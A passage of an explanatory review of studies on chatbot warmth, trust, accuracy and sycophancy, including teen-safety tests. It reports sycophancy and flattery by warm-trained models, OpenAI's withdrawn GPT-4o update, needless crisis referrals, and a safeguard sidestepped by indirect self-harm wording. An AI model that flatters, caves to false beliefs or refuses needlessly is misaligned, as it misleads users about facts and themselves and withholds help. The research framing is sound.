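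Warmth increased trust only slightly, but it seemed to increase trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one.

The other participants met chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone feels, raised trust by half a point. Affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling, made the chatbot seem more human but didn't change trust. Friendliness did raise trust a little, so the results are a problem for advocates of honest warmth, who expect a chatbot's claims that it has feelings to mislead people more than kind wording does. However, the participants only gave ratings and never had to rely on an answer.

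Results also depend on whether people talk to a chatbot or only read about one. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 Germans a news article about a medical chatbot. Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but only when the article stressed the risks of AI rather than progress. Describing it as warm and empathetic had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

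In a second experiment, 868 Germans chatted with a real chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some used Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others used InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai but trusted it no more than InfoBot. In the researchers' statistical model, Kai gave people a stronger sense of someone being there, which was linked to higher trust, but something else about Kai was linked to slightly lower trust, and the two roughly cancelled out. Perhaps some people took a chatty avatar less seriously as a source of science, though the researchers didn't test this.

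Hearing a chatbot's answers aloud can make them seem more accurate. Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Everyone got the same answers, but some people also heard them in a computer-generated voice. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less inclined to check its answers elsewhere.

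The word "I" had no general effect on how accurate the chatbot's answers were rated, but it raised ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" made the chatbot sound like an expert on medication but like someone merely giving an opinion on careers. If they are right, removing "I" could reduce misplaced trust in answers about medication and increase it in answers about careers.

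### Trust with money at stake

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries about a chatbot they had just used, then ran an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries that measured trust by how much money people sent to the AI. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a name, used emojis and colloquialisms, varied its response speed to mimic human pauses, and showed warmth and empathy. The least human-like version was quick, neutral and factual. After the conversation, each person received 100 points, worth 2.5 US cents each, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled this amount, and the AI decided how much to give back. People had reason to send a lot only if they expected the AI to return a good share.

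People sent almost the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least (p = .97, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none). This result seriously challenges the idea that a human-like manner raises trust in general. Warm language is supposed to suggest good intentions, and a game about whether a partner will share its winnings tests belief in good intentions more directly than a quiz would. But the game didn't test whether people accept wrong answers, because it didn't involve any answers.

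The rise in self-reported trust in Brazil and the fall in Japan are only tentative evidence of differences between countries, because both came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned ones to turn up chance results. The fall in Japan also occurred with a chatbot that had a name and typed like a person but kept a factual tone, so it doesn't show that Japanese users distrust warmth.

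In this experiment, people who saw the chatbot as more human also tended to trust it more, and Cohn and colleagues found the same correlation. Yet making the chatbot more human-like didn't raise overall trust in either study. Some people may be more inclined than others both to see machines as human and to trust them. A developer therefore can't use a survey that finds this correlation to predict how removing a chatbot's name would affect trust.

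### Agreeing with a cheerful chatbot that is wrong

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the most direct test of reliance. In the study, 199 adults aged 19 to 78 used a chatbot to help them answer six hard multiple-choice questions. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot gave the Anopheles mosquito, which spreads a deadly disease and does not eat people.

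Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to questions at random. The researchers produced neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so the factual content stayed the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

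The researchers then estimated how much the warm tone changed the odds that a person would choose the chatbot's answer. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published coefficients and their standard errors.

| Chatbot's answers | Coefficient for warmth | p | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | 95% interval |
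|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | .030 | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Right | 0.66 | .057 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| All | 0.47 | .077 | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people agreed more with the warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong, because only that result passed the usual threshold of p < .05. But the coefficients for wrong and right answers differ by only 0.06, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either, so it is more likely that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even that is tentative, because the result for all answers together, the closest test of the researchers' hypothesis, missed the threshold.

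The effect on discrimination depends on how often people accept right and wrong answers to begin with. Suppose a participant is average on the model's other measures and her first answer from the chatbot was wrong. The published coefficients imply that she would accept about 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones from the neutral chatbot, and about 85% and 53% from the warm one. Her discrimination would fall from 0.40 to 0.32, a smaller fall than in the invented example of plain and warm voices. But each coefficient is so uncertain that the real change could be a much larger fall, no change, or an improvement.

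Surprisingly, the warm tone didn't make people significantly less accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. This may be partly because each question had four options. A person who rejected the mosquito could still choose another wrong animal, so some of the people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answers would have been wrong anyway. Many practical decisions have only two options. The girl with the headache can either play or sit out, so if the chatbot wrongly tells her to play, rejecting its advice would be enough to make her right.

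The warm tone had no significant effect on checking either. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out that a warm tone moderately discourages checking.

When the researchers asked people how they had decided what to believe, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth. Four of them held it against the chatbot, including one who called it "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers infer that warmth usually works without people noticing, but people may also have left it out because it had no effect on them.

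A flaw in the analysis makes all these estimates harder to interpret. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted chatbots only after they had spent the whole task with either a warm or a neutral one, then controlled for that trust as though it predated the task. If warmth raised their trust, and trust led them to accept more answers, then controlling for trust removed part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The same problem affects the confidence and difficulty ratings that participants gave after each question. The researchers could have avoided it by simply comparing how often the two randomly assigned groups accepted right and wrong answers.

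Other features of the study may have hidden a larger effect. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a fairly warm one. The researchers also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some were probably rushing, but others may have been the most trusting users.

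### A colleague's story and an official's voice

A much larger effect appears in a study of health workers. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, India, mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots. ASHAs are women who support mothers and newborns in their own communities, often with little training or supervision. The researchers asked them whether they would follow the chatbots' advice, which was wrong about half the time.

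Info-Bot gave the advice plainly. ASHA-Bot cited the percentage of local colleagues who did the same, ASHA-Friend-Bot told a colleague's story, and Health-Dept-Bot cited official guidelines. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and others were harder in practice, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility and her family objects. The table gives the share of answers the workers said they would follow.

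| Chatbot | Routine, right | Routine, wrong | Harder, right | Harder, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| ASHA-Bot | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

On routine questions, the workers accepted the friend-like chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones. With the official-sounding chatbot, their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.81. They also liked the friend-like chatbot best, choosing it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with another chatbot. They chose the official-sounding one in only 11 of its comparisons.

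These percentages come from very few judgements. The 90% works out as 18 of 20, and the 9% as 1 of 11. Overreliance was significantly higher with the friend-like chatbot than with Info-Bot. Discrimination was lower, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .095).

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from warmth. Besides sounding friendly, ASHA-Friend-Bot said things like "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said BCG should be given at birth". Real testimony from someone who would know would be a fairly good reason to believe the advice. One worker said she had trusted an answer because another ASHA would know "what happens in our kind of village". A chatbot can be warm without inventing a colleague's experience, which is plainly dangerous.

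The official voice may have helped only because the workers already knew the guidelines. One said the formal style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, which was how she spotted the mistake. A 13-year-old who has never read guidance on concussion would have nothing to compare the advice with, and might believe a wrong answer because it sounded official.

The interviews also suggest that a friendly manner may get people to ask questions they would otherwise keep to themselves. One worker had typed 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100, and her supervisor scolded her for it in front of 15 colleagues. After that she stopped asking about her mistakes. She thought she would learn faster from a chatbot that told her about other ASHAs who had made similar ones. Quizzes don't measure this benefit because researchers supply the questions.

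### Believing that a chatbot has a mind

Warmth could mislead people by making them think that a chatbot understands and cares about them. If so, other things that encourage this belief should also increase reliance. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed 470 American adults either no video or a short one that presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more thought and feeling, but they trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video did (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale).

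In a follow-up, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. They chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They were also bad at telling when Theta was wrong, accepting 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may already have had mistaken beliefs about the topics.

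The machine video, which explained how a model predicts the next word, did help people slightly with one kind of error, answers that contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's answers said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. People who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62% for all participants. Thinking of Theta as a companion didn't make people noticeably less alert to the contradictions.

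Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, compared people who already held different views of a language model. Those who thought it was intelligent tended to take more of its advice, but those who thought it had feelings did not. A user can evidently believe that a chatbot has feelings without believing that it is right.

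These two studies count against the idea that warmth misleads people mainly by making them believe in a chatbot's feelings. Warmth could still mislead people by putting them in a good mood or making disagreement feel impolite, and neither requires any belief about what the chatbot is. These explanations would fit well with Lee and See's affective process, in which a feeling of ease influences judgement directly.

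### Why the results differ

Researchers often change different things to make a chatbot warm or human-like. Kai had a name, a face and a friendly style, and the friend-like health chatbot had invented colleagues. Yazan and colleagues changed only the wording and emojis, so their experiment isolates tone best. But "Amazing question!" is both flattering and friendly, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

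The task probably matters too, because tone should have most influence when people have little else to judge an answer by. Kadambi and colleagues varied competence so widely that people could see when the chatbot was useless. In the quiz about tigers and mosquitoes, the questions were obscure and websites disagreed, so a small effect of tone could decide which answer people chose. The girl asking about concussion late at night is in a similar position, except that a mistake could hurt her. That risk might make her more eager to hear that she is fine, but it might also make her more careful. Cohn and colleagues found that people said they would be more likely to check answers about health and medication than answers about travel.

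Some measures also detect small effects better than others. A general trust rating reflects a person's overall opinion of a chatbot, so it could stay the same even if a friendly tone changed a few close decisions. It could also rise with no change in behaviour if people were being nice about a chatbot they had enjoyed. The null results on stated trust and in the money game therefore make a large effect on reliance less likely, but they are compatible with a modest one.

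Culture and working life may explain some of the rest. The Indian health workers often turned to a colleague first because their supervisors were kilometres away or likely to scold them, so a chatbot that sounded like a colleague fitted that habit. A newly appointed worker who didn't yet know her colleagues said she found it easier to go by the department's guidelines. Teenagers may also differ depending on whom they already turn to for advice.

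All these experiments measured people's responses within a single session. Over several weeks, a user would have more chances to catch a chatbot's mistakes, but might also grow attached to it. De Visser found that trust in human-like advisers fades slowly, which suggests that attachment could make the user slower to learn from those mistakes. In a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. These outcomes don't show whether people became better or worse at spotting wrong answers.

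### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of three chatbots that gave identical information: a plain one, a kind one that made no claim to feel, and an affectionate one that also claimed to have feelings, made promises and flattered the user. Comparing the plain and kind chatbots would show the effect of kind wording alone. Comparing the kind and affectionate chatbots would show whether these additions do further harm, as advocates of honest warmth expect.

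The researchers would randomly choose which answers were wrong, and each question would be a choice between two actions, so that following bad advice always counted as a mistake. They would measure trust before the first conversation and after the last, and record whether people checked the answers. The main result would be the difference in discrimination between the groups, with no adjustment for anything the chatbot's tone might have changed. The study would run for several weeks, and people would later find out whether some of the answers had been right, as pupils do when they get their homework back.

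It would also need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose that warmth lowers discrimination by 0.08, as in the calculation from the quiz, and that people's underlying discrimination varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With about 100 in each group, as in the quiz, they would have that chance only if the fall were about twice as large. If each person saw ten right answers and ten wrong ones instead, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the original fall.

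Including teenagers would limit what the researchers could ask, because nobody should give a 13-year-old false advice about her own head injury. They could instead ask what a character in a story should do, and correct every false answer at the end, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with the health workers. But a girl may judge advice about a character's headache more calmly than advice about her own the night before a match she badly wants to play.

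## Whether warmth makes the system itself less reliable

If making a chatbot friendlier also makes it wrong more often, a teenager who trusts it as much as before now trusts it too much. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to ask a plain and a warm version of the same system the same questions and count each version's errors.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the main test of this kind in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They drew 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They balanced the sample across types of conversation such as factual questions, advice and creative writing.

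The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite every reply in a warmer style. In the instructions, published in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they asked for empathy, reassurance, an inclusive "we" and the manner of someone talking to a trusted friend. GPT-4o also had to keep all factual details unchanged and avoid emojis. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals.

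The researchers then fine-tuned five models, training them further to imitate the warm replies. The models were Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. The researchers scored a text's warmth by how much more likely it was to follow words like "My friend said" than words like "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned versions warmer.

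Both versions answered questions from four sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, a disinformation set covers conspiracy theories, and MedQA comes from medical exams. The researchers reworded the MedQA questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. They used 500 questions from each set except the disinformation set, which has 125. GPT-4o scored the answers, and people checked a sample of the scores.

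The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers put the average rise at 7.43 points, close to the seven extra errors per hundred in the invented example of a warm and less accurate chatbot. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a plain-language summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that most models will correctly deny that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response" and said it can sometimes provide relief.

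The researchers also added sentences to the questions. In these sentences, the user might express a feeling, describe how they regarded the chatbot, say how much was at stake, or state a wrong answer as their own belief.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
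| Deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. For example, one model estimates the gap for questions with neither a false belief nor an emotion at 6.8 points instead of 7.4. But the effects of sadness and false beliefs are large. The original language models also made more errors when users stated a false belief, and the 11 points are in addition to that increase.

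The result for sadness is a particular problem for calibration. A teenager would have to trust a warm model less when she is upset, which is when she is probably least inclined to doubt a kind reply.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger range for the increase in the warm models' error rates, 10 to 30 points. Only three of the averages above reach 10, and none comes near 30. The main text doesn't derive the range, which probably describes particular models under particular conditions. In a chart of results by model, Qwen-32b lost more than 20 points of accuracy in its worst conditions, while GPT-4o's losses stayed below 10 points. Seven to 12 points is therefore the better guide to a typical loss.

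The university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), misreports a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, 10% more mistakes makes 22, but a rise of 10 percentage points makes 30. The average relative increase across the four sets was about 60%, so the press release understates it.

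### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks. The first tested general ability, and the warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that ran only these standard tests could easily conclude that the warmer version was just as good.

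The second check adjusted for length, because the warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877) and shorter replies contained more errors. This reduced the average rise in error rate only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

For the third, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. This is the best evidence that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors, since the warm and cold models were otherwise trained in much the same way.

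In the last check, the researchers did no training and instead gave the same three models the warm instructions as a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's messages. Developers often create personas this way. The losses were smaller and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. In a much simpler check, Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, gave one model instructions for 17 characters, and it answered the factual questions correctly as every character. The questions were few and easy, such as one about the Great Wall of China, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

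The *Nature* experiment has other limits. All five models date from 2024, and current ones make far fewer errors. The researchers produced warmth mainly by one method, while companies use more elaborate training that may also reward accuracy. Every question had a clear answer, unlike many requests for advice, and no human users took part. The researchers also concede that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. Such messages are probably more common among teenagers asking about their health. The girl with the headache, for example, could easily send one.

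### The case against blaming warmth

The cold models were a good but incomplete comparison, because nobody had trained a model on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They trained three small models on each of three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source: one with the original replies, one with warm replies, and one with a tone that adapted to the topic.

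They also built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely, in a warm and an adaptive version. In the adaptive version, maths answers were direct, medical answers professional, corrections of the user firm, and emotional support warm. The table averages the published changes in accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, rounded to the nearest point.

| Model | Chat logs, original tone | Chat logs, warm | Chat logs, adaptive | Closer examples, warm | Closer examples, adaptive |
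|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | −6 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6 | −6 | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9 | −5 | −8 | −1 | −3 |

Training on the original replies reduced reliability as much as training on warm ones. When the training examples resembled the test questions, even a uniformly warm model lost almost no reliability. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from training models on one kind of material and testing them on another.

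That seems right for these small models, but it doesn't refute the *Nature* result. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained their models on about a tenth as many conversations, and their cold models, all much larger than these, showed no comparable loss. Both teams could be right if heavy retraining damages a small model whatever the tone, while lighter retraining damages a larger one mainly when the tone is warm. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MedQA, while the models in the *Nature* study wrote their own answers, which leaves more room for a comforting half-truth.

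Their experiment also provides little evidence about false beliefs, where the *Nature* study found some of its largest effects. On their sycophancy test, the Llama model resisted the user's view in fewer than 4% of cases before any extra training, so warmth had little room to make it worse.

Some of their other results suggest that warmth can make a model less accurate. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without training it, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, so unsuitable training data can't explain the fall. Part of it may come from the scoring, which required answers to match a reference and may have penalised chatty ones. The same instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped it to reason, but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

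After training on the closer examples, the uniformly warm models also scored 7 to 29 points lower than the adaptive ones on a test of honesty under pressure. The test checks whether a prompt can push a model to contradict what it otherwise states as its belief. So a warm model may keep its medical knowledge and still be more likely to contradict it.

Shi and colleagues also found that putting emotional sentences around medical questions lowered the original Llama model's medical reasoning score from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes gave crisis resources instead of answering the question. A girl who wrote that she was desperate about her headache might get a helpline number and no advice about concussion. Training on the closer examples greatly reduced this drop.

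### Flattery in personal advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined whether chatbots side with users too readily in quarrels, which questions with an answer key can't show. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 accounts of disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or otherwise problematic. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes, although the researchers had chosen only disputes in which the forum judged the user to be in the wrong.

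These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the rates don't describe everything a chatbot says when someone asks for help. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, places the tests between March and August 2025, so the models are old by current standards.

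The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose mean age was 38. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people whose side was backed rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

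The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers told the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from that chatbot's criticism making people more contrite. A chatbot that simply asked how the other person saw the quarrel would have been a fairer baseline.

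People still rated the flattering AI's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will reward the behaviour that made these people worse at judging themselves.

One of the experiments varied style as well as content. Some people read replies written in the voice of a close friend, and others read replies in a neutral, machine-like voice. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and flattery did about as much harm in either voice. Warmth could still matter indirectly, because the *Nature* experiment suggests that training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to agree.

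All these conversations were short. Sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, according to Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University and was interviewed for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already released a model with this fault to the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company wanted to improve the model's personality and make it more intuitive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive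 actions. The company changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's explanation fits the preference for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found. The update included several changes, one of which was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. It has since promised to block a launch over such problems even when the test results look good.

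The episode isn't a clean test of warmth because OpenAI changed memory and the use of recent data at the same time, and it didn't report whether the model made more factual errors. But it does show that a company can make a chatbot worse and still get good results on its usual tests and approval from its users.

### Kindness without agreement in newer models

Models released in 2026 still give in to users, though developers can reduce this considerably. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue with eight of these models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. Another model scored whether the chatbot gave in without good reason and whether it acknowledged the feelings and circumstances the user had shared. For example, if a user said his friends had humiliated him for thinking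 the earth is flat, a good reply would sympathize with him about the humiliation while maintaining that the earth is not flat.

With an ordinary prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. In 94% of the failures, the problem appeared after the first reply. This supports Calacci's point and means that single-question tests miss most failures.

Telling the models to put accuracy first cut these sycophancy failures from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra. It also made the models colder, and Gemini's failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third prompt, tested on four models, asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. With that prompt, sycophancy failures were 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6 Astra, both below the original rates, and there were almost no failures of acknowledgement.

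This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to be kind and truthful, but the researchers tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere. Even with that tuning, it produced more sycophancy than the purely factual prompt on all four models. Training data may also help. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) taught small models to stay warm while refusing more harmful requests, although their method was not designed to prevent factual errors.

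### Tests with simulated teenagers

None of these experiments used questions from adolescents. Researchers who pose as teenagers have conversations closer to the ones that matter here, but they have mostly compared chatbot products rather than tones.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of general assistants and companion chatbots. One researcher played three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted, and one with a substance use problem. He tried each role on 10 general assistants and 15 companion chatbots. Two paediatricians, who didn't know which chatbot had written what, rated the 75 conversations, and the team analysed the data between March and July 2025.

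| Share of conversations | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic reply | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The companions did far worse, but the paediatricians also found them less empathetic, so excessive warmth is a poor explanation. Weaker safeguards are a more likely one, since all ten assistants had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions. The study supports keeping teenagers in crisis away from the companions it tested. As Brewster pointed out in the Science News article *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, nobody compared the replies with those of real clinicians, so the study can't show how the better chatbots compare with professional help.

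For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford tested the general assistants ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI in late 2025. They used teenage accounts for all but Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. The chatbots often responded well to a single, explicit message about suicide or self-harm. They did much worse in longer conversations where symptoms emerged gradually, as they tend to in conversations with teenagers.

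Indirect wording could be enough to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Education Week (2025) reports that when a tester mentioned self-cutting, ChatGPT directed them to mental health resources. When the tester instead described "scratching" to "cope" and the scars it left, ChatGPT suggested three products from a pharmacy chain.

Common Sense Media argues that an empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying real help, and that teenagers may carry over the trust they developed by using chatbots for homework. Both claims are plausible, but the group didn't compare a warm version of any chatbot with a plain one, so its tests provide evidence about reliability but not about the effect of tone.

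Other tests had mixed results. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer models respond much better than older ones to explicit statements from simulated young users. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful content 44% of the time, including a plan for suicide. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* found replies that were both friendly and firm. When a simulated adolescent kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots sympathised with the wish and explained why they didn't recommend it. But they didn't ask about the adolescent's circumstances, which a doctor surely would.

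Most of these results predate the current models. In a newer test of ChatGPT for Teens, from August 2026, Common Sense Media found both needless crisis referrals and missed problems.

### What each position needs to show

The *Nature* experiment supports the case for removing warmth, but a plainer voice wouldn't necessarily make an existing chatbot reliable. A model can flatter in a flat tone, and Cheng and colleagues found that this does just as much harm. Removing warmth carelessly may also produce the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues measured, and a teenager who feels brushed off may stop mentioning an important symptom.

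Shi and colleagues give some reason to think that developers can repair the damage warmth does, at least to factual accuracy. But good scores on general benchmarks and satisfied users don't prove a repair, since the *Nature* experiment and OpenAI's experience showed that a model can get worse despite such signs. A company that sells a warm chatbot to teenagers should have to test the warm version itself, in conversations of realistic length with sad users who believe something false.

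The evidence that a chatbot can be kind without agreeing with the user favours honest warmth. But honest warmth would keep much of the reassurance, caring language and validation specified in the instructions behind the *Nature* study's warm models. Those instructions didn't include promises of devotion. Dropping claims to feel may therefore leave the accuracy problem unchanged, unless developers also train the model to disagree kindly.

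An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train a current model on the same material in four tones: the original, cold, kind but without claims to feel, and openly affectionate. They would do this with small and large models, and repeat the training with examples in which the chatbot corrects an upset user. The test questions would come from real questions adolescents ask about their health, and clinicians would supply the answers. Some questions would come only after several messages.

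Comparing a chatbot's error rates with and without added warmth would be much cheaper than a trial with teenagers and would put nobody at risk. If warmth raised the error rate from 20% to 27%, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with about 600 questions for each version, assuming the versions' answers were independent. Showing that a repaired model had lost no more than one or two percentage points of accuracy would take several thousand questions.

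## Whether adolescents are more easily misled than adults

Adolescents could be more easily misled than adults in two ways. They could accept more wrong answers from any chatbot, or a warm tone could increase their acceptance of wrong answers more than it does adults'. Suppose adults accept 40% of a plain chatbot's wrong answers and 50% of a warm one's. If 13-year-olds accept 60% and 70%, they catch fewer errors than adults, but warmth adds ten percentage points for both groups. That would be a better reason to improve the answers and teach young users to check them than to restrict warmth. If 13-year-olds instead accept 40% and 70%, warmth adds 30 points for them, three times the increase for adults. That would be a good reason to restrict warmth for the young alone.

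Direct evidence is scarce. Most studies of adolescents include no adults, and the few that present wrong answers don't vary the adviser's warmth.

### Reasons to expect a difference

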